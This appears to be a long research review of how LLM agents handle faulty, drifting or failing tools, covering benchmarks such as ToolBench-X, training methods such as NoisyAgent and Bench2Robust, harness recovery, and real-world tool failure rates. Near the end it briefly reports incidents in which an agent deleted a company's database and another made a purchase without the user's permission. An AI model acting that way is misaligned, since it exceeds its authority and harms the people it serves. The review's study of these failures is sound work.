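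One failure came from a description that was accurate but unhelpful. An agent had to find morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai using a ticket tool that accepted place names or station codes. With the original description, the agent searched by city name and got all the trains. The revised description added that another tool could supply station codes. The agent looked up the codes and searched only between two particular stations, so it missed trains from the others. Its rating fell from 10 to 5, although searching by city name would still have worked.

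The lower ratings in this experiment show that the revised tool sets were harder to use. Most of the experiment does not test contract drift, because the descriptions change along with the code. It also does not directly test adaptation, because an agent in the main test reads the current descriptions at the start of each run and doesn't have to unlearn the old ones.

Liu and colleagues also tested real updates, using 50 older server versions that still ran and 86 of the tasks. GPT-5.4's rating was 7.56 with the current versions and 6.63 with the older ones, and both Claude models also did worse with the older versions. The researchers take this as confirmation that the simulated problems occur in practice. But the simulated updates made newer versions harder to use, while the newer versions of the real servers were easier to use. The tasks may suit the current versions better, for example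 because the older ones lack some useful tools. To measure how much an update harms performance, researchers would need tasks that an agent can complete with either version, and an agent that had already learned to use the older one.

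## Recognising a fault and recovering from it

To get past a faulty tool, an agent usually has to notice the fault, identify it, and respond in a way that suits it. In the earlier example, the price of Mei Davis's bottle arrives as 5404 because the shop has switched to cents. One agent accepts the number and promises her $5,404. Another sees that the price is absurd but blames a temporary glitch, so it repeats the call and gets 5404 again. A third works out that the price is in cents but then does not file the return. All three runs score 0, but each agent needs a different remedy.

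A single success rate is the product of the three abilities. If an agent notices 60% of faults, identifies 70% of those and acts correctly on 80% of the ones it identifies, it recovers from about 34% (0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8). If a hint names the fault, the agent no longer has to notice or identify it, so its recovery rate rises to 80%. If the agent acted correctly only 40% of the time, the same hint would raise its rate from 17% to 40%. The benefit of a hint therefore depends on how well the agent can act on it. This calculation leaves out agents that recover without noticing the fault, as many did on HotpotQA.

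### Noticing and acting can move in opposite directions

Kraishan measured how often models noticed a fault separately from how often they changed their next action, using three pairs of models from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families. Each pair had a reasoning model and a version without reasoning. In October 2026, the reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 points less often than the versions without reasoning, but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Their recovery rate was 2.4 points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

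Both measures have weaknesses. A language model judged whether the agent had noticed the fault by reading what it wrote after the faulty result, so an agent that noticed the problem but didn't mention it was counted as missing it. A new action is also not always better, since repeating the same call is often the right response to a timeout.

Noticing a fault was only weakly linked to recovering from it. For the same type of fault, the odds of recovery were about 1.5 times as high when the agent noticed the fault. After Kraishan also allowed for differences between models, the ratio fell to 1.3, which could be due to chance. The clearest case is a tool that disappears during a run. Agents noticed this 91% of the time, but only 39.9% of these runs ended in the same state as a fault-free run, compared with 63.3% when there was no fault.

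Kraishan told two Claude models to check briefly, after every call, whether the result was what they expected, but this did not help either. They detected 59.6% of silent errors with the instruction and 60.6% without it. Zhu and colleagues' warning that tools might fail did improve scores when tools returned wrong values. A specific warning may therefore work better than a general request to check, although the models and tasks were different.

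### ToolBench-X

Tian and colleagues tried to find out which ability agents lack. Their benchmark, ToolBench-X, published in June 2026, has 1,106 tasks and 4,956 tools. Each task has one exact answer, such as the calories in a meal or a discount code that several shops accept. Most tasks use four tools, and each task has one of five kinds of fault:

| Fault | What goes wrong | How to recover | Average score, 12 models |
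|---|---|---|---|
| Specification drift | The tool's fields, types or units differ from its documentation | Work out what the new fields or units mean | 42% |
| Invocation error | The agent picks the right tool, but its arguments get lost or changed on the way | Check the inputs and rebuild the call | 26% |
| Execution failure | A valid call times out or crashes | Retry a limited number of times or use another tool | 33% |
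| Output drift | The value arrives in an unexpected form, such as with added units | Extract the value and convert it to the required form | 58% |
| Cross-source conflict | Sources are incomplete or disagree | Check each source and resolve the differences | 32% |

A language model wrote the tasks and the Python code for the tools. The researchers kept tasks whose tools led to the right answer before any fault was added, and a language model then edited the working code to add one. For each task, a program checked that both the clean path, without the fault, and a planned recovery path, with the fault, reached the right answer. Five reviewers spent 800 hours checking the tasks, and the researchers kept 1,106 of 1,250 candidates, some after repairs.

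Running the recovery path shows only that someone who already knows the fault can reach the answer. An agent also has to find that path from what it sees, within ten rounds of one action each.

The best of the 12 models, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, solved 51.3% of the tasks. GPT-5.4 solved 45.3%, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 42.5%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 41.0% and Kimi K2.6, the lowest, 21.2%. These scores come only from runs with faults, so they don't show how much the faults lowered each model's score. The researchers gave each task a fault that suited it, so the table's averages for different faults come from different tasks, and the tasks with invocation errors may simply be harder.

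### What agents do after the first error

After the first failed call, agents retried the same tool in 44–76% of runs, depending on the model, and stopped immediately in fewer than 12%. A model's first response to a failure didn't predict its success. The strongest model and some much weaker ones retried often, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, which often switched to another tool, had a middling score. Making more calls didn't explain success either. GPT-4o made more calls per tool listed in a task than Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite did (0.95 versus 0.77), but solved only 35.9% of the tasks.

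Tian and colleagues sorted all 8,130 failed runs into four groups. In 48.6% the agent kept making calls without recovering, and in 26.7% it gave up early or returned an invalid answer. In 13.4% it used the tools but reached the wrong final answer, and in 11.3% it used too few tools. The boundaries between groups depend on median call counts, so the exact shares are somewhat arbitrary.

The differences between models are still useful for choosing a fix. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite gave up early in 58% of its failures, while GPT-4o continued without success in 73% of its own. An instruction to keep trying might help Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite but would probably do little for GPT-4o.

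### A hint compared with ten more rounds

On a sample of 200 tasks, Tian and colleagues compared four conditions with five models:

| Condition | What the agent gets | Change in score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty tools | One attempt of up to ten rounds | – |
| Faulty tools and extra rounds | After a failure, ten more rounds and a record of the failed attempt | +3.5 to +11.5 |
| Faulty tools and a hint | After a failure, a short explanation of the fault | +25.5 to +35.5 |
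| Clean tools | The same tasks with working tools | about +35 to +50 |

GPT-5.4-Mini, for example, scored 48.5% with faulty tools, 52.0% with extra rounds and 84.0% with a hint. Across the five models, hints recovered roughly 60–80% of the score lost to faults. Tian and colleagues conclude that diagnosis is the main bottleneck and that an agent can often recover once it knows which fault it faces.

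The extra-rounds condition is a good control. Only failed tasks get a second attempt, so a second attempt can only raise a score, with or without a hint. Hints raised scores by 24–32 points more than extra rounds did, so most of their benefit must come from something other than another chance. The agents with extra rounds also knew that their first attempt had failed, but knowing this without knowing what had gone wrong helped only a little.

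### Is diagnosis really the bottleneck?

The hint may include part of the fix as well as identify the fault. In the prompts that Tian and colleagues published, a hint can specify which fields a call needs or require the agent to convert a value to another format. In the refund task, the hint "prices are now in cents" would still leave the agent to decide what to do, whereas "divide the price by 100" would give it the correction.

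The two conditions also have different retry rules. Without hints, the prompt allows an agent to retry each failed tool only once on its own initiative. If a tool fails twice before working, an agent that obeys this rule can't recover by retrying, however well it understands the fault. The rule doesn't apply to agents with hints, so some of their advantage could come from being allowed to keep trying.

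The choice of tasks also makes diagnosis seem more important to recovery. Every task started with tools that worked on the fault-free path, and the five models solved most of the sampled tasks when there was no fault. An agent that identified the fault therefore had little else to overcome. On harder tasks, more agents would understand the fault and still fail.

Some of the output faults may test the format of an answer more than the ability to recognise an unreliable tool. The scorer requires an exact match, so an agent that finds the right number but adds a unit can fail. Formatting probably explains only a small part of the loss, because output drift had the highest average score of the five faults. Human judgement also agreed with the scorer on 97 of 100 checked tasks.

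The comparison therefore shows that information about the fault could prevent most of these failures, but it doesn't separate identifying a fault from knowing how to respond. The published prompts also allow a label that names the kind of fault but gives no advice. Comparing that label with a full hint, under the same retry limit, would help separate the two abilities.

### NoisyAgent

Evidence from training suggests that an agent's weak point can be taking action. *Learning to Act under Noise* (Chen et al., May 2026) describes a training method called NoisyAgent and examines 23 shop tasks that the trained model completed under noise but the original model did not. In 78% of them, the original model had gathered all the information it needed but never took the final action. In one, a customer confirmed that he wanted to return a keyboard and a mouse, and the agent began recommending desk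 lamps. The 23 tasks are a selected group, but it is not clear that an explanation of the fault would have helped in cases like this.

NoisyAgent uses reinforcement learning, as ToolRL does. Some of the model's attempts at a task are clean, and others have unclear user requests or faulty tool results. The method compares each attempt only with others of the same kind:

A = (r − μ) / σ

Here r is the attempt's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of rewards in its group, clean or perturbed. When A is positive, the model becomes more likely to repeat what it did. Suppose six of eight clean attempts succeed and two of eight perturbed ones do. Then A is 0.58 for a clean success and 1.73 for a perturbed one. If all sixteen attempts were in one group, A would be 1 for both. Using separate groups therefore gives more credit for succeeding when the tools are faulty.

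Training starts with only clean attempts. When the success rate under one type of noise comes within 5 points of the clean rate, the method makes that noise more severe and more frequent, up to half of all attempts.

The table averages the published scores over six scenarios from τ²-bench and VitaBench. "Clean training" uses the same learning method without noise.

| Model and training | Clean score | Score with noise | Retention |
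|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, original | 19.3% | 14.9% | 77% |
| Qwen3-8B, clean training | 28.6% | 22.1% | 77% |
| Qwen3-8B, NoisyAgent | 29.9% | 25.9% | 86% |
| Qwen3-32B, original | 28.7% | 21.5% | 75% |
| Qwen3-32B, clean training | 35.9% | 27.5% | 76% |
| Qwen3-32B, NoisyAgent | 37.7% | 32.1% | 85% |

Training without added noise accounts for most of the improvement over the original models. Adding noise raised scores by another 4 or 5 points on noisy tasks and 1 or 2 points on clean ones. The gains on clean tasks are small, but they appear in all six scenarios for both models, so they are less likely to be due to chance than a single result would be.

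According to the paper's appendix, the training tasks came from τ²-bench and VitaBench, which were also used for testing. Both versions practised on these benchmarks, so the overlap doesn't make the comparison with clean training unfair. But the absolute scores may overstate how well the models would do on unfamiliar tasks.

Mixing clean and perturbed attempts turned out to be essential. Chen and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-8B on the delivery tasks:

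| Training | Clean score | Score with noise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8% | 11.8% |
| Clean attempts only | 21.3% | 16.0% |
| Noise in every attempt | 14.8% | 13.3% |
| Mixed, with fixed difficulty | 21.5% | 20.0% |
| Mixed, with rising difficulty (NoisyAgent) | 22.3% | 21.5% |

The model learned almost nothing when every attempt contained noise, and it did worse on noisy tasks than a model trained without noise. Gradually raising the difficulty added only about a point. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) also finds that too many faults interfere with learning. It trained a 3-billion-parameter model with tools that failed at random, then tested the model with working tools. Scores held up when 5% of calls failed during training but fell at 10%.

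### Bench2Robust

*Bench2Robust* (Chen and colleagues at Amazon, August 2026) combines training with written advice. Training begins with tasks where retrying works, then adds tasks that require switching tools, and finally tasks where every route is blocked.

A completed task earns a reward of up to 1, with deductions for long runs and repeated calls. A failed task earns at most 0.3, depending on how many of the required actions the agent took. Four identical calls reduce the reward to 0, which discourages endless retries. An agent that stops correctly gets no credit for completion, so the results don't show that the model learned when to stop.

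The advice, which the researchers call Bayesian Tool Memory, is a block of text in the prompt. It contains:

- an estimate, for each tool and type of error, of how often a run still succeeds after that error
- a list of alternative tools
- rules such as retrying at least once, checking the data after a switch, and handing the customer to a person only when other options have failed

Each estimate is α / (α + β), where α and β represent past successes and failures. The model used this memory during training, and the researchers then tested it with and without the memory on 402 shop tasks that it had not trained on:

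| Qwen3-4B | Clean score | Score with faults |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.3% | 20.1% |
| Training only | 64.5% | 26.4% |
| Memory only | 65.3% | 36.9% |
| Training and memory | 63.9% | 40.8% |

Written advice (memory) alone raised the score by 16.8 points, while training alone raised it by 6.3. The order was the same for Qwen3-8B, which rose from 33.3% to 37.4% with training, 39.3% with memory and 41.4% with both. Using both did not clearly change scores on tasks without faults, but it made the smaller model use about two-thirds more tokens (units of text) on tasks with faults. Each training result comes from a single run, so another run might give a somewhat different gain.

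After each test task, the memory updated its estimates based on whether the benchmark had scored the run as a success, which a real agent often wouldn't know. In a separate test that included the training tasks, the score with faults was 23.2% without memory, 37.8% with fixed estimates and 41.6% with updates. Most of the gain therefore doesn't depend on knowing the outcomes. With the rules and the list of alternatives but no estimates from past runs, the score was 33.7%.

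The results by type of fault also suggest that diagnosis may be the bottleneck for some faults but not others. With timeouts, memory raised the success rate from 12.4% to 32.5%. A timeout message already identifies the fault, so the original model probably responded badly to faults it could recognise. In one run, it handed the customer to a person after a single garbled reply, although it could have looked up the account by email. With wrong values, memory lowered the success rate from 33.8% to 29.2%, perhaps because advice on handling errors doesn't help an agent that hasn't noticed one. Training and memory together raised the rate for wrong values to 39.8%.

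### Faults absent from training

Real services will produce faults that nobody included in training. NoisyAgent and *Bench2Robust* provide little evidence about how agents handle such faults, because each uses similar kinds of fault in training and testing.

*Bench2Robust* tests whether its training carries over to other kinds of task. Without any memory, the model trained on shop tasks scored 33.4% on airline tasks with faults, compared with 30.7% for the original model. It solved 30 of 200 BFCL tasks (15%) instead of 27, and 23 of 114 telecom tasks instead of 22. All three gains are small enough to be due to chance. Adding memory written for each new domain to the trained model raised the airline score to 39.7% and the BFCL score to 18.5%. Much of what helps may therefore be specific knowledge, such as which airline tool can replace another, that training on shop tasks can't supply.

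Zhou and colleagues got a modest gain on runtime errors from training on altered names and descriptions, which is the most direct evidence about unseen faults. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) inserts an unexpected result, such as a notice that a value is out of date, into a successful run and trains the model to make a corrective call. It generates these changes automatically, without using any knowledge of the variations in the test, which is a useful precaution against teaching to the test.

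A stronger test would leave one type of fault out of training at a time. For example, researchers could train a model on every fault except stale data, then test it on stale data. If it does no better than a model trained on clean tasks, it has probably learned responses to particular faults rather than a general habit of checking.

### What the harness can do without the model

The harness can deal with some faults before the model sees them, and make others easier to notice:

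| Measure | What it helps with | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic retries, with a limit and growing delays | Short outages and rate limits | Long outages, and actions such as refunds that are unsafe to repeat without an idempotency key |
| A time limit on each call | A tool that never answers | The original call may still take effect later |
| A check of each result against the documented format | Missing, renamed or wrongly typed fields | Wrong values in the right format, such as $45.04 instead of $54.04 |
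| A label showing when the data were last updated | Old records that look current | The agent has to decide how old is too old |

The last three measures can make a silent problem visible. Kraishan recommends checking values as they reach the agent, because monitoring that counts only error messages misses the same faults that agents miss. But a format check would not catch the price in cents, since 5404 is a valid number. The harness would need a rule about plausible prices or a field for the currency unit.

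A harness can also diagnose faults itself. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* describes one that detects a failure, classifies it, chooses a matching response and checks the result. For example, it retries after a timeout but fetches new data when a record is stale. On 100 simulated tasks with no language model involved, it succeeded in 98.8% of runs, compared with 94.5% for a harness that only retried. The difference was larger when each could make only one recovery attempt (94.0% against 85.3%), because neither could try again after a wrong first response. Without the classification step, the success rate in a related test fell from 99.3% to 95.7%.

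Blind retries would often work less well in practice than in the simulation. The simulation draws faults afresh on each attempt, so retrying alone succeeded in 73% of the runs with stale data. A real cache might return the same old record every time, which would make choosing the right response more important.

There is much less evidence from a real model. On 15 tasks, the harness that classified faults, the one that only retried and one that started again with a new plan all succeeded every time. In a separate comparison of 60 runs, adding the final check raised the share of runs with a detected fault from 20.0% to 46.7%, but the success rate only from 96.7% to 100%, a difference of one run. In the simulation, the check also eliminated undetected wrong answers, which occurred in 13–18% of runs with the harnesses that lacked it. Those errors came from fixed templates on tasks with known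 answers, but for an ordinary customer request, the harness may have nothing reliable to check the answer against.

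## Whether injected faults predict performance in real use

The case for fault injection depends on a series of claims:

1. Standard benchmarks give agents tools that work.
2. Tools in real use often don't work.
3. Injected faults resemble real ones, both in kind and in frequency.
4. The agent being tested resembles the one people deploy.
5. An agent can still solve the perturbed tasks.
6. A clean score therefore overstates how well the agent will do in real use, and the drop under injected faults shows roughly by how much.

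If tools sometimes fail and agents don't always recover, a benchmark score measured without injected faults misses some failures that happen in real use. To estimate how many, researchers also need realistic faults, a realistic agent and solvable tasks.

### How often real tools fail

Most benchmarks provide working tools. In *EmailBench* (2026), which tests agents on office email tasks, only 4 of Claude Sonnet 4.5's 1,170 tool calls failed, although the model failed a much larger share of its tasks. MCP-Atlas, like Gaia2, is an exception. According to *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026), it uses production MCP servers that return real rate limits and format mismatches.

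There is less agreement about how often real tools fail. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, tried to start each of 400 randomly chosen installable MCP servers once, without credentials. Only 48.8% started properly, while 37.5% failed to start and 13.3% needed credentials. Of 24 hand-picked, well-known servers, 66.7% started. For servers hosted online, *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) reports that only 76 of 179 listed servers were reachable, and *Exposed by Design* (2026) reports that 193 of 464 working servers were unreachable about three days later.

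Many of these servers are probably abandoned or temporary. A company would normally connect its agent to servers that start, so these figures are weak evidence of how often calls fail once an agent is in use.

Two companies have published widely different figures for deployed agents. Aident AI's *What 4,187 Production AI Agent Tool Calls Reveal* covers calls that its customers' agents made to outside services from August 4 to 16, 2026. Of these, 910 failed (21.7%), and the daily success rate ranged from 52.2% to 94.5%. In 131 of the failures, the customer had run out of credits, had not connected an account or had not approved a risky action. Another 770 were "action errors", a category that includes both outages and mistakes in the agent's calls. Aident AI warns that its figure is not an industry-wide rate.

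The coding tool Cursor reports far fewer failures. Heule and Katz write in *Continually improving our agent harness* that its engineers brought all tool calls to "at least 2 or often 3 9s of reliability", meaning that at least 99%, and often 99.9%, of calls succeed. It is unclear whether the failures counted include errors caused by the model, such as trying to read a file that doesn't exist. The tools may explain part of the difference between the companies, since a coding agent often works with files in its own environment.

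Agents can also lose access to their own model. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering* found that 5% of its customers' calls to language models returned an error in February 2026 and 2% in March. Rate limits caused 60% of the errors in February but less than a third in March, so the frequency and causes of real faults can change within a month.

Even when tools fail, other mistakes may matter more. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) examined Claude Sonnet 4.6's work in ServiceNow, a business software platform, and concluded that unreliable tools were not the main cause of its failures.

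### Logs, bug reports and a model's judgement

Researchers have chosen which faults to inject in several ways. AgentNoiseBench drew on logs of people using agents, AgentRobustBench linked its faults to bug reports and published studies, and ToolBench-X used a language model to choose a fault to suit each task.

Logs are in principle the best basis for injected faults because they record both successful and failed calls, so they can be used to calculate a failure rate. However, AgentNoiseBench took only its categories from logs. Bug reports omit successful calls, and a model can generate a plausible fault without any evidence that it occurs.

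Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, used GitHub to estimate the relative frequency of different faults. They collected 57,240 discussion threads about 1,774 MCP servers, and GPT-4o classified each thread by the type of failure and how long it lasted. Two researchers also labelled a sample of 117 threads by hand, with high agreement.

The MCP-Injector software sits between an agent and its tools and injects faults in the same proportions. About 71% are error messages, 19% are altered results, and 10% are delays or calls that never return. Most importantly, 91% of the faults are permanent, so they recur on every later call they affect.

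Iannillo and colleagues tested two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, on 25 tasks in three agent frameworks. A language model scored task completion out of 10, and the average score fell 60%, from 8.08 to 3.23, across 450 runs with faults.

Only the mix of faults comes from GitHub, not their overall frequency. About 88% of the runs contained at least one fault, and the average was more than four. Permanent faults are probably also overrepresented on GitHub, because a developer is more likely to report a tool that never works than one that timed out once. Iannillo and colleagues acknowledge this bias and call their mix a stress profile.

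Their altered results also imitate silent errors only roughly. MCP-Injector replaces random characters or words, or changes the type of a value, and these changes are often easier to notice than a price of $45.04 instead of $54.04. It does not shorten results or change their documented format.

Other evidence from GitHub helps show what kinds of fault exist. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (2026) identifies 73 types of fault in 833 threads, and a survey of 55 developers confirmed that all 27 of its broader subcategories occur in practice. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026) counts 133 server and tool configuration problems, 63 of which involved calling or running a tool.

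Many real errors are more specific than a timeout. *MCPToolBench++* (2025) recorded error messages from MCP tools about a missing browser program, a session that no longer exists and a file the tool could not find. Repeating the same call would not fix these errors, but installing the browser or starting a new session might. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* argues that simulated tools with stock error messages cannot reproduce such faults.

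Some perturbations may be rarer in practice than in benchmarks. Afsar compared the names and descriptions of 2,756 tools from working MCP servers and found no near-duplicates between servers. In BFCL version 4, 16.7% of the distinct tools had a near-duplicate. Tests that add an almost identical tool from another service may therefore exaggerate a real problem. However, Afsar's method compares wording, so it would miss two tools that do the same job but have different descriptions.

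### The harness around the model

The same model can face different faults in a test and in a product because the harness may handle some of them before the model does. According to *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Google's agent framework has an add-on that retries a failed tool up to three times with advice for the model, while OpenAI's framework turns the error into a message. A brief timeout might therefore be harmless in one product and end the task in another.

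Some studies reduce this problem by testing software that people use. The MCP-Injector experiment tested LangChain and OpenAI's Agents SDK alongside the framework from MCP-Bench. Agents using LangChain lost about 0.8 to 0.9 fewer points out of 10 than those using the other two, but the evidence for either difference is weak. Agents using the MCP-Bench framework also encountered 8.6 faults per run, compared with 2.3 for LangChain, so better error handling may not explain the whole gap between them.

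A deployed harness can also change quickly. Heule and Katz describe spending weeks adapting Cursor's harness to each new model, including its prompts and the format of its editing tool. A fault test of the model in a standard harness would not measure the effect of that work.

### Real sessions in DuMateBench

Realistic tasks are easier to obtain than realistic faults. Niu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built the 200 tasks in *DuMateBench* from anonymised sessions on DuMate, a commercial agent platform. They chose a request from each session and restored the conversation and files as they were just before it. Reviewers then checked that the request was faithful to the original and that an agent could complete it from the restored files. Most tasks combine several kinds of work, such as searching the web and writing a report.

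The researchers chose the faults themselves. They blocked some network connections, slowed others and made the first attempt to read text from an image fail. For example, every 45 seconds there was a 35% chance that the agent would be unable to look up web addresses for six seconds, so lookups were unavailable for about 5% of the running time on average. The researchers did not report how often such faults occurred in the original sessions. Every run included faults, so the results do not show how much the faults lowered scores.

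DuMateBench shows how much a model's score depends on the agent it runs in. Claude Opus 4.8 scored between 58.2% and 85.5% across five agents. Niu and colleagues then added outdated, duplicate and conflicting files to the workspace. With the most clutter, Opus 4.8 lost 1.7 points in DuMate's own agent and 20.1 points in another, Hermes. DuMate's agent may have had an advantage because the tasks came from its users, and some of the benchmark's authors also work on DuMate.

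The researchers also examined 50 failed runs from each of two agents, DuMate and Claude Code. Problems with the environment or missing software were the main cause of 24% of DuMate's failures and 6% of Claude Code's. Although every run included deliberate faults, most failures had another main cause, such as running out of time or misunderstanding the request.

### When the fault removes the answer

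The tested recovery paths in ToolBench-X are good evidence that its perturbed tasks remain solvable. The evidence is weaker for permanent faults in MCP-Injector, where each task uses only one server, so there may be no other source for the missing information.

Faults on the live web raise the same problem. In one DuMateBench task, an agent had to report on a Chinese power company's share price and recent news. Its search tool and a backup service both failed, and it could not find another source it could verify. The agent marked the news section "unverifiable", and the researchers classified the run as a failure. A user might have preferred that report to one with invented news.

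Agents can solve some tasks without the tool. In the MCP-Injector experiment, one agent did every conversion in a unit-conversion task from memory and scored 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the request. Counting only answers that used tools appropriately raised the loss on this measure from 58% to 63%.

### The Princeton results

The best evidence against large losses comes from a study that Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton presented at ICML 2026. They tested 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 165 GAIA tasks and the 26 τ-bench airline tasks without corrected answer keys. In separate runs, they perturbed the tools, the data format and the wording of the requests.

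Princeton University's leaderboard gives these scores for retention, capped at 1:

| Perturbation | Average of 15 agents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Tool faults | 0.97 | 0.81–1.00 |
| Changed names and formats | 0.95 | 0.82–1.00 |
| Reworded requests | 0.86 | 0.76–0.96 |

Twelve of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their fault-free score when tools failed. Rewording the requests hurt performance more, which Rabanser and colleagues find counterintuitive. GPT-4o rewrote each request in a casual style with typos and abbreviations, such as "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower?"

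The changes to names and formats were mild. In τ-bench, `flight_number` became `flightNumber` and a departure time of 14:00:00 became 2:00 PM. When the researchers renamed a parameter, they also updated the tool's definition and translated the agent's calls back to the original name. The agents therefore had accurate documentation, so their high scores are not evidence that they can handle contract drift.

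### How many faults reached the agents

The stated fault rate was 0.2, but the agents may have seen far fewer faults. In the pseudocode in the paper's appendix, the software around a tool selects 20% of calls for a fault and then makes up to three attempts to recover. These succeed with probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and the agent receives a fault only if all three fail:

0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021

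About 2% of calls would then return a fault to the agent. In a task with ten calls, 19% of runs would contain at least one such fault, compared with 89% if the agent saw every fault. The text beside the pseudocode describes the agent as retrying the calls itself, so it is uncertain which version the researchers used.

In the pseudocode, a fault also rarely lasts, because calling the tool again has a 98% chance of working. The failed call never runs, so repeating it cannot cause a second refund. Timeouts, server errors, rate limits and network errors make up 90% of the faults, and the rest are incomplete, unreadable or empty results. No fault returns a value that is complete and plausible but wrong. The appendix does not cite any logs or incident counts for these proportions.

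Rewording may have seemed more harmful than tool faults because every run in the rewording test had a reworded request, while most runs in the fault test may have had no fault that the agent could see. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their perturbations cover only some of the changes that agents meet in practice.

### Why other studies found larger losses

Zhu and colleagues' *When Tools Fail* helps to connect the Princeton results with the much larger losses elsewhere, because it compares temporary and lasting errors on the same tasks. The table uses the five models from that study whose results appear earlier:

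| Test | How common the faults are | Does repeating the call help? | Share of clean score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Princeton | About 2% of calls, by the pseudocode | Almost always | 0–19% |
| *When Tools Fail*, temporary error | One tool in every task | Yes | 0–36% |
| *When Tools Fail*, lasting error | One tool in every task | No | 50–65% |
| MCP-Injector | At least one fault in 88% of runs | Almost never | 60% |

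How long a fault lasts is the best-supported explanation. The 60% loss with MCP-Injector falls within the range for lasting errors in *When Tools Fail*, although the tasks and scoring differ. The MCP-Injector experiment cannot test this explanation, because only 9 of its 1,905 faults were temporary or intermittent.

The frequency of faults also matters, as the *Bench2Robust* experiments with different fault rates showed. In *When Tools Fail*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 36% of its clean score when each task included one temporary error. If only 19% of runs had contained such an error, the loss would have been about 7%. An agent that seems fragile in one study could therefore score 0.93 in the Princeton test.

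The agents that Zhang and colleagues tested did much worse with silent errors than with visible failures, so tests with many silent errors should produce larger performance losses than the Princeton test.

These experiments show that the duration, frequency and visibility of faults each affect scores. These factors might account for the gap between the Princeton results and the others, but this is still a conjecture because none of these studies ran the same agents under both kinds of test.

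Model strength is a less convincing explanation. The three least accurate agents in the Princeton study (17–28% accuracy) all scored 1.00 for tool faults. In the MCP-Injector experiment, the larger model kept no more of its clean score than the smaller one, but the margin of error was wide and the two models had similar clean scores. A proper test would apply the same faults to models with a much wider range of abilities.

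Small samples add uncertainty. Each of the 26 τ-bench tasks is worth almost 4 percentage points, and if each ran once, a score of 80% would have a standard error of about 8 points. Chance could hide a moderate drop in one agent's score, but it is unlikely to explain why so many agents scored high.

The cap at 1 cannot explain the high scores either. If faults had no effect, some agents would by chance score slightly higher in the perturbed runs and others slightly lower. The cap removes the gains but keeps the losses, which lowers the average. It also hides how much the results vary by chance, since a score of 1.00 could mean no change or a large accidental gain.

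### From a failure rate to an expected score

The failure rate in real use determines how much a drop under injected faults matters. The table applies the results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 from *When Tools Fail* to a task with ten tool calls. It assumes that calls fail independently and that a run with any fault has the same success rate as a run in that study.

| Share of calls that fail | Runs with at least one fault | Expected score, temporary errors | Expected score, lasting errors |
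|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 76.7% | 76.5% |
| 1% | 10% | 74.3% | 72.2% |
| 21.7% | 91% | 51.4% | 31.3% |

The first two rows use Cursor's figures and the third uses Aident's. From a clean score of 77.0%, the same test results imply that the model would lose less than 1 point at Cursor's lowest rate and more than 25 points at Aident's. The third row is an especially rough estimate because most runs at that rate would contain several faults, and some of Aident's failures were the agents' own mistakes or missing approvals.

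Other features of a benchmark can affect scores more than faulty tools do. Flaws in τ-bench's airline tasks, for example, probably made GPT-5's score far too low, while cooperative simulated users may make scores too high. A score measured without injected faults can therefore underestimate performance in real use, even if the tools are unrealistically reliable.

The incidents that Rabanser and colleagues use to motivate their work also had little to do with failing tools. One agent deleted a company's database, another made a purchase without the user's permission, and a New York City chatbot gave illegal business advice. The paper's appendix lists measures that could have warned of each incident, including consistency, calibration and sensitivity to rewording, but not robustness to tool faults. The researchers made this list after the incidents, so it does not show that the measures would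 have predicted them.

The newest models in the Princeton study date from April and May 2026, and the evidence on later models covers narrower skills. For example, Xu and Wu's September 2026 tests showed that GPT-6 Astra was still sensitive to the wording of an error message, but the tests covered single turns and didn't measure the drop in score on a whole benchmark.

To find out whether fault tests predict real performance, researchers would have to compare the test results with what happens after deployment. Cursor already collects suitable data. Heule and Katz describe how the company gives different versions of its harness to different users and measures how much of the agent's code remains in their projects after a set time. A company could run the same versions through a benchmark without faults and a fault test, then check which test's ranking of the versions better matches the results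 from users.
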